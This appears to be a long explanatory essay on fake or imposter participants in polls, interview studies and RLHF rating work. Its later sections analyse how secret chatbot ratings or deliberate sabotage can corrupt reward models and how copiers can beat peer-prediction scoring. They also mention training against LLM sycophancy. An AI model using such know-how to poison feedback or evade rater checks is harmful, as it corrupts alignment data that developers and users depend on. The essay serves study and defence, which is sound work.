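| Trap questions | Weak | Very weak | Useful against careless answers |
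| Verified panel | Weak, unless it tracks repeat users | Strong against large numbers | Fairly strong |
| Probability sample | Weak, though there is less to gain | Strong against large numbers | Strong |

None of these measures helps if the pollster invents the answers. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a polling firm confessed in August 2026 to faking results in two prominent races. In October a second firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted that it had no real data behind most of its releases, after FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, examined its raw data and asked it for comment. The New York Times and other organizations had already included Wedgewood's numbers in their coverage or averages, according to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026). Anyone who relies on a new pollster should ask for the individual responses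 and for proof of who supplied the respondents, because a table of percentages is easy to make up.

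## How can interview studies tell who has had the experience?

An interviewer can learn more about a respondent than a pollster can, because she may talk to each person for an hour or more and can ask follow-up questions. But she first has to find people who have had the experience she is studying, such as raising a disabled child, fleeing a country or leaving a violent partner, and there is usually no list of them. Many survivors of abuse never told a doctor or the police, and undocumented migrants have good reason to stay out of official records. Researchers therefore advertise and rely on people to say truthfully whether they qualify.

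*Imposter participants* are people who join a study by falsely claiming to have the experience or condition it is about. Interview researchers have worried about them much more since the pandemic, when many replaced visits with video calls. Video calls make it possible to interview people who are too ill to travel, but also people on other continents. Interviewees in the studies described below received the equivalent of about $30 to $50. Lough Dennell, Dowrick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do You Know Who You’re Talking To?* that such a sum can be worth much more in another country's currency.

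Payment tempts some people to lie about whether they qualify for a study. *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) tested this with members of an American survey panel, who were invited to answer a few questions about vaccines. When payment did not depend on vaccination status, 52.2% said they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months. The share rose to 63.1% when only vaccinated people could earn the $5, and fell to 46.5% when only unvaccinated people could. Across all the groups, the team estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of those who didn't qualify lied to get in. Offering $20 produced no more lies than offering $5. That should reassure researchers who want to pay fairly, but the panel had a fixed membership, and a larger reward in a public advertisement might attract more strangers.

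Paying participants nothing would remove the financial incentive to fake the experience, but it would also drive away most participants. *Digital Deception* (2026) describes a survey that obtained 142 genuine responses in 17 hours when it offered $15, but only 24 in 60 hours when it offered nothing.

### Two studies that recruited online

*Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research* (Sharma, McPhail and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to recruit Australian families of young children with neurodevelopmental disorders. The researchers advertised on an organization's public Facebook page, offered an A$50 voucher, and received 254 replies within 24 hours. They chose 25 people for interviews or group discussions.

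Three of the five people due at the first discussion turned up. All three kept their cameras off, two would only type, and their answers about hospitals and doctors were vague. Afterwards, all three asked for a different voucher. The researchers realized that the vouchers they had sent worked only in Australia, while the kind two of the three wanted also worked abroad. They then found that the IP addresses of the people they had selected did not match the Australian states those people had named. Two people interviewed for 15 minutes each that day turned out to have the same voice.

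The team canceled the remaining sessions and invited 94 other applicants to a stricter screening. Nineteen completed the form, but none gave a phone number or seemed genuine, so the team stopped before analyzing anything. The organization then advertised the study in its newsletter and in a closed Facebook group of nearly 3,000 screened members, which produced two interviews. Both women kept their cameras on, talked for at least 45 minutes, and referred to their children by name.

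Sharma and colleagues concluded that all 254 applicants were probably imposters, but they had checked only about 44 of them, and a few of the rest may have been real parents. An internet address is also imperfect evidence, since a private network or a phone company can make an honest person seem to be in another state.

*Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble in two American studies, one on attitudes to giving biological samples for research and one on genetic testing for cancer. In the first, some people in a Los Angeles online discussion refused to speak and typed answers that matched websites word for word. In the genetic testing study, more than half of the people interested consented within the same three hours, and more than half of that group said they had had cancer, unlike earlier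 recruits. Some later contradicted their own forms, for example by saying they had never had the genetic test they had reported.

The researchers left the suspect data out of their analysis. In the genetic testing study, the ethics board supported the exclusion but told them to pay everyone who had completed an interview or discussion, because their protocol did not allow them to withhold payment.

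### What AI adds

Concern about imposters in interview research predates ChatGPT. Husted, Dowrick and colleagues (2025), in *Imposter Participants in Synchronous Qualitative Research*, trace it to an article from 2004. Ridge, Bullock and colleagues (2023) reported British cases in a letter, *‘Imposter participants’ in online qualitative research*. The letter appeared less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so those interviewees probably did not use ChatGPT.

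LLMs have made false applications much easier to write. Quinn, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Imposter Participants*, report that a British study of financial insecurity and serious illness received hundreds of applications that an LLM had written or helped to write. These applications repeated the same phrases and described the illnesses vaguely. Sharma's applicants also sent long, similar letters. A chatbot produces letters like these when someone asks it for several versions of one letter, but a person could also write them from a template.

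An imposter can also use a chatbot during the interview. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about using chatbots for their mental health. Some participants seemed to be reading out a chatbot's answers, which were fluent and full of psychological jargon but vague. Vagueness isn't a reliable sign, though, because a current model can supply convincing details if given a backstory. Kaplan, Garg and colleagues (2025) warn of this kind of evasion in *Scammer Participants and AI-Assisted Interviews in Qualitative Health Research*, which draws on their interviews with expectant parents who have a rare genetic condition.

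Neither Sharma's team nor Harden's reported an artificially altered face or voice, but they might not have noticed a convincing one. Sharma's team compared recordings and found that one person had given two interviews, but voice-changing software would have defeated that check.

### Which checks work?

Most advice about checks comes from researchers' experience and has never been tested. Husted and colleagues found 15 papers on imposters in live interviews and discussions, of which six were commentaries and seven described individual cases. New guidance, *Mitigating the risk of imposter participants in qualitative research* (2026), draws on workshops with researchers and the public, so it too is based mainly on informed judgment.

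Recruiting through a clinic or community group that already knows its members is probably the most promising measure. Sharma's study offers a rough before-and-after comparison, in which the same project attracted crowds of imposters from a public page and two convincing participants from a closed group. *Fraudulent ‘Participants’ Are Ethical Concern* describes a team that held video calls with supposed emergency nurses, who sat in a dark room at what should have been midday and couldn't answer basic questions about their work. The team then found real nurses through local contacts and interviewed them in person. However, a clinic knows only the people it has treated, so a study of why some people with eating disorders never seek help can't recruit them through one.

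Screening calls deter some imposters. None of Sharma's 19 later applicants would give a phone number, and Quinn and colleagues judged that combining postcode checks, British phone numbers and short introductory calls helped filter out false applicants. But *Too little, too late* (2026), a study of young adults with migraine, also collected phone numbers and screened applications, and still judged two of the three people in one discussion to be imposters. Their introductions did not match the forms they had filled in. Such a mismatch is better evidence than a vague manner, because the interviewer can ask about it and an honest person can often explain it.

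Some teams ask questions that should be easy only for someone with the experience. *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer* (2026) reports that after 29 imposters came to the study through Facebook, the researchers began asking each person where they had been treated. A chatbot can name a suitable hospital in seconds, so follow-up questions matter more. A former patient on the research team could ask how the days after treatment went and would probably recognize an answer copied from a leaflet.

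Requiring a camera makes it harder for one person to pose as several participants, but it doesn't show that a participant has been ill. When Harden's team in Los Angeles asked people to turn their cameras on, some left and others showed a blank screen. Lough Dennell and colleagues describe a gentler version, in which the interviewer asks for a few minutes of video during small talk, before the recording starts.

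Confirmation of a diagnosis is much stronger evidence if it comes directly from the clinic, since anyone can now forge a letter. It still doesn't establish what the illness was like. Requiring it also excludes people who are waiting for a diagnosis and those who don't want their doctor to know what they say about their care. Ridge's team used a simpler check for health workers, an email from a National Health Service address.

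Changing the payment has had mixed results. Sharma's team announced in its second round that it would offer only the Australian voucher, but 19 apparent imposters still applied. Delaying the interview or the payment may work better. Lough Dennell and colleagues found that suspicious applicants wanted an interview within 48 hours, and that offering ordinary dates discouraged them. *Identifying “imposter participants” in research studies* (McDill, 2025) reports advice to pay people only after researchers confirm that they are eligible. But a long wait for payment would be hardest on the poorest participants, so a team that checks eligibility before the interview should pay promptly after it.

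To test these checks properly, researchers could ask a clinic to recruit real patients, pay other people to pose as patients with a chatbot's help, and count how many of each group the interviewers reject. One team did something similar for surveys when it tried its AI tests on 211 people in person.

### Warning signs that honest people also show

The usual warning signs sometimes contradict each other, and the length of an application is a poor guide to whether the applicant is genuine. In *We’re on the journey now together* (2026), a study of people close to someone with an eating disorder, the two suspected imposters wrote very little when they applied, while genuine applicants typically introduced themselves. In Sharma's study, the imposters wrote long letters and the genuine participants wrote one sentence.

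Other signs have innocent explanations. A woman may keep her camera off because she shares a room or fears being recognized. Trauma can leave gaps in her memory, and illness can make her too tired for long answers. In a study of migration, an accent may mean only that she migrated. Lough Dennell and colleagues add that someone who writes terse emails may have dyslexia or know little English, and that several emails may arrive at once because a support group has just discussed the study. Asking about money is also a weak sign, particularly in a study like Quinn's, where genuine participants are short of money.

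How suspicious a warning sign should make an interviewer depends on how the participant was recruited. Suppose that 80% of imposters and 20% of genuine participants keep their cameras off, a likelihood ratio of 4. If nine in ten people who reply to a public advertisement are imposters, someone who replies and keeps the camera off is 97% likely to be an imposter. If a clinic referred the participants and only one in twenty is an imposter, the probability is 17%.

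Sharma and colleagues sensibly advise looking for several warning signs together, but the signs may not be independent. Fear alone could make a participant hide her face, answer briefly, use a new email address and avoid naming her hospital. Counting these as four separate reasons for doubt would be a mistake, like counting ten screenshots from one phone as ten pieces of evidence.

Excluding people for such signs can distort the findings even if it removes every imposter. Suppose 40 genuine people volunteer for a study of abuse, and ten of them have severe trauma. Five of those ten keep their cameras off, as do three of the other 30. If the team rejects all eight, 32 people remain and the share with severe trauma falls from 25% to 16%. Readers would conclude that survivors are coping better than they are. The rejection is also a testimonial injustice if the team's suspicion comes from prejudice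 about how a credible victim talks.

Suleman, Gogoi and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of not knowing who we are talking to in qualitative research*, object to the word "imposter" because it implies an intent to deceive, which researchers can rarely prove. They prefer "uncertain encounters", and want stricter checks where a false account could do more harm, such as in research that guides clinical policy. They also argue that a doubtful interview may still be informative, for example about the stories people tell about an illness. That is reasonable for a study of those stories, but in a study of how often nurses explained a drug's side effects, an invented patient's answer is wrong. Suleman and colleagues accept that doubt matters more where a finding depends on specific experience.

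Lough Dennell and colleagues would rely mainly on the interviewer's skill at getting to know people through an extra conversation and tactful follow-up questions. This is kinder than demanding documents, and it gives a nervous person time to relax. But people are barely better than chance at recognizing lies, so an interviewer's feeling that someone is genuine deserves little weight. The extra conversation is most useful when it gives the interviewer details to compare. Lough Dennell's group also had a second researcher review doubtful recordings, which helps limit the effect of one person's bias.

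### Reporting who was left out

Parks, Albury and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, give an unusually clear account of their exclusions. Sixty young adults in Jamaica and Britain took part in their discussions, and the team removed seven, all from the first two online groups in Britain. The reasons included unfamiliarity with British supermarkets and emails from other time zones. They say that neither a missing camera nor an interest in payment was enough on its own. The researchers considered repeating the two groups, discarding them or keeping everything, but deleted only what the seven had said, to avoid wasting the genuine participants' time.

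The seven imposters may still have influenced what remains, because other people in those groups were replying to them. Parks and colleagues also introduced short screening meetings for later groups but did not record how many people they turned away.

Harden and colleagues recommend that studies show imposters in the diagram that traces participants from first contact to final analysis. They don't give imposter totals for their own two studies, but they admit that they relied mostly on circumstantial evidence and may have accepted some imposters and excluded some genuine participants. A useful report would state how many people the team excluded at each stage, why, and who decided. It could also analyze the doubtful interviews separately and tell readers whether including them would change any conclusion. Publishing the exact screening questions is riskier because future imposters can read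 them.

### One imposter among twenty interviews

One imposter makes up 5% of a study with 20 interviews but only 0.05% of a survey with 2,000 respondents, where a single false answer hardly changes the result. An interview study usually reports themes instead of averages, so one invented story can add a problem that nobody has or supply the most memorable quotation. In *Impostor Syndrome*, Rand, McGraw and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of imposters and valid participants and found that the imposters had meaningfully changed the study's findings.

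Imposters who say only obvious things can also lead a team to stop recruiting too early. Interviewers often stop when new conversations no longer add new themes, a point they call saturation. Several generic interviews in a row can look like saturation, so the team should check for it again after removing the imposters' interviews.

Imposters often come in groups, so they can make up as large a share of a survey as of an interview study. A hundred among 2,000 respondents is 5%, the same as one among 20 interviewees. But a large study can test how much the doubtful answers affect its results. *The detection and management of attempted fraud during an online randomised trial* (2023) describes a trial of feedback for health professionals in which the researchers compared their main results with an analysis that kept the less suspicious answers from the affected period. They found only minor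 differences. A team with 20 interviews can't rely on statistics to deal with imposters, but it can reread every transcript and call people back.

Group discussions need stricter checks than private interviews, even when a false account wouldn't change the findings, because an imposter compromises the other participants' privacy. In a group of abuse survivors, an imposter hears what the others went through, and may learn their names and see their faces. The researcher can't undo this by deleting the imposter's words afterwards.

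## What happens to alignment when human feedback is not genuine?

False answers from people who rate chatbots can affect everyone who uses those chatbots, whereas imposters in an interview study mislead the readers of one paper. This is because AI companies train their models partly on such ratings. The main method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. The purpose of RLHF is *alignment*, which means making a model behave in line with human goals and values. A typical rater reads two answers to the same prompt and reports which she prefers. As with a pain rating, nobody has a record to check this self-report against.

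### How ratings become a reward

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps:

1. Raters compare possible answers to a prompt, for example by choosing the more helpful of two.
2. If several people rated the same answers, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that can score any answer.
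4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It assumes that each answer has a reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

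If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair that many people have rated, the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share who chose A to the share who chose B.

The formula takes no account of who made each choice. Suppose 45% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the difference in reward should be −0.20, in favor of B. A chatbot chooses A 80% of the time, and 20% of the recorded choices secretly come from it. By the mixture formula for survey answers, the recorded preference for A is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 80%, or 52%. The difference in reward becomes +0.08, and the reward model now scores A higher even though most people prefer B. Any share of chatbot choices above about 14% would reverse the result.

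The fourth step can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. With the standard penalty, full training multiplies the original odds of giving A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the chatbot originally gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, it would give A about 12% of the time after training on people's real preferences, but about 69% of the time after training on the contaminated ones.

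One reversed pair among many thousands would hardly matter. But if the chatbot that raters use tends to pick a certain kind of answer, such as a longer one, the same error will recur across the data, and the reward model will learn that tendency as a human preference.

### AI use among paid raters

The early evidence on AI use by online workers comes from writing tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on MTurk a dollar each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a detector on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT. It classified 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on how certain they required it to be. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms.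 With only 46 summaries, however, the true share could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 summaries from Prolific were AI-written. In a second experiment with 720 people, asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the abstract as a picture so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Workers' own reports of AI use were unreliable. Of the 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted using it.

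The AI summaries in that experiment kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), but were more alike. They might have pleased a client who only wanted good summaries. However, the researchers had chosen the task because an earlier study had used it to learn how information gets lost when people summarize, and AI summaries would have ruined that study.

More recently, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who collect such data, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures don't show what share of the answers involved AI, and some researchers may have missed AI use in their data. Researchers who were worried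 about AI use may also have been more willing to take the survey.

The researchers mostly judged by eye. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned answers that came back unusually fast, while only five used detection software. More than half excluded the suspect answers, but six had kept some in their data without any special treatment. AI text can enter a training set unnoticed in this way. (Nine of the 155 respondents admitted that they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey too.)

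These figures concern written answers, so they are a weak guide to preference ratings. A rater who only clicks A or B saves no typing by consulting a chatbot, but she may save a lot of reading if the two answers are long explanations of tax law. Her click also leaves no text for a detector or researcher to examine. Sehgal's team found that people on Prolific use ChatGPT for choices and ratings as well as for writing.

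### What nobody outside the companies knows

AI companies buy most of their ratings from contractors instead of collecting them on research platforms, and they publish little about these workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found that Meta's papers on its Llama models described tests of raters' reading, writing and judgment. The papers did not give the number of raters or their demographics, or make clear whether the tests applied to the people who compared answers.

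Journalists have found AI use among these contractors but have not been able to measure it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time", and one admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of them, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Futurism relays a report by Inc. magazine, based on internal documents, that contributors to a Scale AI program training Google's systems between March 2023 and April 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

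These accounts establish that the problem exists, but dismissals are a poor measure of how common it is. A company that fires many people may have many cheats or only a vigilant review team. The reviewers' methods could also harm honest workers. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use detection software, because it is unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and fast completion. They are also told not to explain their suspicions, since that would help cheats hide. An honest worker who is fast and often uses dashes could therefore be accused and have no way to answer.

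Raters can also give false feedback without any AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Random choices pull the recorded preference toward 50%, which shrinks the difference in reward but can't reverse it. Deliberately wrong choices can reverse it if there are enough of them.

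Companies could fill much of this gap without naming anyone by publishing the share of ratings they discard, how often raters make the same choice when they see the same pair twice, and the results of occasional supervised sessions in which raters have no access to a chatbot.

### When developers use AI raters openly

Many developers now deliberately collect ratings from AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a language model compares the answers. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model judges which answers follow them. According to Coyne, initial studies found that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback or better on benchmarks, and cost much less.

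AI ratings can also resemble human ones closely. *TaP* (2025) compared ratings of 300 pairs of answers. Human raters agreed with each other almost 80% of the time and with LLM raters about as often, or 90% of the time in the best case. The LLM raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used AI raters openly, listing the models and giving them nearly the same guidelines as its human raters.

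Even if AI ratings are this good, one reason to fire a contractor for secretly supplying them is that the contractor may use an old free chatbot, and nobody can find those ratings afterwards. A developer who uses AI openly can choose a strong model, write careful instructions and remove its ratings later if they turn out to be biased.

Developers who openly use AI raters decide whether to trust them by comparing their ratings with people's. AI ratings secretly passed off as human distort this comparison too. Suppose an AI rater agrees with people 75% of the time, but 20% of the supposedly human ratings come from the same model, which agrees with itself 95% of the time. The developer will measure agreement of 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 95%, or 79%, and may replace more human raters as a result. If the AI raters that replace them supply the ratings for the next comparison, the error can grow.

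How much else the developer loses depends on why it wanted people's ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, which he calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. He places OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mainly in this category because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favored raters who agreed with them. A secret AI rating does relatively little harm here if the chatbot chooses what the designers would have chosen.

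In the second role, raters provide *evidence* that the designers lack. A rater who stammers, for instance, knows something from experience about whether a reply would humiliate someone with a stammer. If she pastes in a chatbot's verdict instead, the designers learn only what they could have asked the chatbot themselves.

The third role is *authority*. Raters help decide how the system should behave because they are a fair sample of the public, somewhat like a jury. A chatbot has no such standing, even if it could predict the public's choices perfectly. People would rightly object if an election office counted predicted votes, however accurate.

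### Do people have preferences to report?

Excluding every chatbot would not guarantee that the remaining ratings express what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine ratings without checking that the ratings are preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

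Other people care about the subject but form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, so different wording can change their choice. Raters may also have stable preferences about different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and another practical.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, one rater scored the same friendly reply to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, but there were only three pairs of requests.

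Leaving out the more inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.19 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Inconsistency therefore did not average out like random noise. A developer who treated all raters alike would get a more permissive reward model than one who trusted only the consistent ones.

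However, the measure behind this result compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of requests. It didn't compare her scores for the same request on two occasions. Because a theme can include both mild and severe requests, a rater who gives 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 95 to a request for encouragement to self-harm would look inconsistent, while one who gives 90 to both would look consistent. The filter may have removed some of the more discerning raters.

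Some verdicts would also change no matter which raters a developer removed. In a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request, 17 verdicts flipped when the five came only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. A majority of five can easily flip when opinion is almost evenly divided. Removing the same number of raters at random would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering improves the resulting reward model is still an open question.

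Their argument does not rest on this number alone. Nobody has a settled view that a polite greeting deserves both 10 and 100, and a system that learns from both scores learns nothing about values. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Stable preferences are most in doubt for political neutrality, emotional support and harm, where developers most want to know what people value.

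Checking for the problem is also cheap. In their example, a developer pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, and showing raters 5% of the items a second time adds $250. The repeats have to come late enough that raters don't remember their first answers.

### Keeping disagreement

Filtering can remove information as well as noise. Suppose ten people rate a joke about wheelchair users, and only the two who use wheelchairs find it degrading. The majority rates the joke harmless. A developer who then drops the two for disagreeing too often loses the raters who knew most about the harm. Coyne similarly argues that people outside a group often can't anticipate how a decision will hurt those inside it.

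He therefore thinks that agreement between raters is the wrong test when the aim is to learn what a community prefers. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, the developer wants to know that split, and the reward model should receive the percentages instead of just the majority answer. Some researchers go further and model each rater separately, so that the developer has to choose openly whose judgments count and by how much. Testing raters against the company's own "correct" answers would defeat the purpose by selecting people who think like the company.

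Ghafouri and colleagues agree that real differences in values deserve to be kept, but a split in ratings doesn't show whether the differences are real. Suppose 60% of ratings favor answer A in each of two groups. In the first, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In the second, nobody has a settled view, and each person picks A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same advantage in both cases, about 0.41. But if the developer asks everyone twice, all of the first group will repeat their choice, while only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) of the second group will.

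In the first group, a chatbot should probably find out which kind of answer a user wants, since giving everyone A would disappoint 40% of them every time. In the second group, either answer will do. A wavering preference can still be informative, as Ghafouri and colleagues concede. If someone chooses A three times out of four, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

Asking a rater the same question twice doesn't expose copying from a chatbot, because models usually give the same answer each time. The copier may look more reliable than an honest person who is torn between two good answers. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters could end up with a larger share of AI ratings than before.

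### Scoring raters without an answer key

A developer can also compare raters with each other using *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score a report against other people's reports when no correct answer is known. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. The idea is that two people who both read the answers carefully tend to notice the same things, so one person's honest choice helps predict the other's.

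Simply rewarding agreement would be a mistake. If only 5% of comments on a website are toxic, a rater who marks everything "not toxic" without reading will agree with careful raters about 95% of the time. A common version of peer prediction removes this advantage by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

The second term compares one person's verdict on one comment with another person's verdict on an unrelated comment. The lazy rater's "not toxic" matches about 95% of those verdicts too, so her score is 0. Someone who clicks at random also scores about 0.

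Suppose that honest raters of chatbot answers agree on 80% of the pairs they both see. Because one choice is more common than the other, they also agree on 55% of unrelated pairs, so their score is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Now suppose that some raters paste every pair into the same chatbot, which gives them the same choice 95% of the time. Measured against each other, they score 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. A method meant to reward effort therefore gives these raters a higher score than the honest ones. The agreement rates in *TaP*, almost 80% among people and over 90% among models, suggest that these numbers are realistic.

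A rater who copies the chatbot's choice while all the others answer honestly scores lower than they do. If the chatbot's choice matches an honest rater's 75% of the time, the lone copier scores only 0.20. But once more than 20% of the other raters are copying, a copier's average score is higher than an honest rater's, and every rater who notices this has a reason to copy too.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works even if each person answers only one question. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

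score for an answer = ln(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and people earn a second score for predicting accurately. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a sign of what others think. People who prefer A usually expect more of the group to choose A than people who prefer B do. Someone who prefers A therefore expects the rest of the group to underestimate A's popularity, so A is her best answer. If everyone else is honest, each person expects to do best by being honest too.

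*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes two conditions from Prelec's paper in which honesty loses its advantage. In the first, everybody already knows how common each answer is, so no answer can be surprisingly common. In the second, people give the same answer for different reasons.

Copying from a chatbot can also distort this method's scores. In the earlier example, 45% of people preferred A, and chatbot ratings raised the recorded share to 52%. If people had predicted 45%, A would look surprisingly popular and score ln(0.52 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.14. Honest people who chose B would lose about the same amount.

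Researchers also apply these methods to AI systems instead of human raters. In the sycophancy paper, they use the truth serum to train models to stop telling users what they want to hear. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores one model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer.

### Subtracting what the chatbot would have said

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction so that raters who copy a chatbot no longer gain an advantage. The developer asks a chatbot to rate the same items and groups them by its rating. The method then compares how often raters agree on the same item with how often their ratings match across different items in the same group.

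Copiers choose A on nearly all the pairs for which the developer's chatbot chose A. They agree 95% of the time on the same pair, but also 95% of the time on different pairs from this group, so their score falls to 0. Honest raters sometimes disagree with the chatbot, and they tend to do so on the same pairs, perhaps because they noticed the same mistake. If they agree 80% of the time on the same pair and 65% of the time on different pairs with the same chatbot choice, they score 0.15.

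| Raters | Same pair | Different pairs | Ordinary score | Different pairs, same chatbot choice | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 55% | 0.25 | 65% | 0.15 |
| Copying one chatbot | 95% | 55% | 0.40 | 95% | 0 |

The copiers get 0 only in the ideal case, where the developer's copy of the chatbot's choices accounts for everything the copiers' choices have in common with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this condition approximately holds, no way of cheating can gain a rater more than a small amount. In their tests, the condition generally failed. Separate answers from the same model still resembled each other more than the adjustment could explain, so two copiers might share an odd choice that the developer's sample missed.

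A weaker condition did hold in most of their tests. After the adjustment, human raters still had more in common with each other than copiers had with each other or with people. This is enough to make honesty a better strategy than what Zhang and colleagues call naive cheating, in which a rater copies or guesses on some items and answers the rest honestly. It doesn't guarantee that honesty is better than forming an opinion first and then blending it with the chatbot's. The condition also held reliably only when the developer used the same model as the copiers. A developer who doesn't know which model they use can calculate the score with several candidate models and keep the lowest.

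Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that MTurk workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by raters from Prolific. They replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the chatbot comparisons, the method scored a real rater above a simulated cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best older method. The older methods were also much less dependable. In the worst tenth of trials, their figure fell to 45% or less, which is worse than guessing, while the new method's fell to 77% or less. On the social media comments, the new method beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points.

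These tests treated all the original raters as honest, though some may have been cheating already. The five models were old or small, and newer ones may resemble people more closely. Real copiers might use several different chatbots, in which case they have less in common and the older methods can pick them out well enough. The method is meant for questions on which people are the best judges. If a chatbot is much better than people at spotting errors in a proof, the adjusted score could reward raters for sharing a mistake.

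Even with 85% accuracy, the method often ranks a cheat above an honest person. Someone whose sincere opinions match the chatbot's gets no credit for them, because the adjustment removes that agreement. A rater from a small minority may also score poorly because few other raters notice what she notices, so the wheelchair users who objected to the joke could look careless. A developer can reasonably use the scores to decide whose work to review or to compare batches of ratings, but should not refuse to pay someone because of a score alone.
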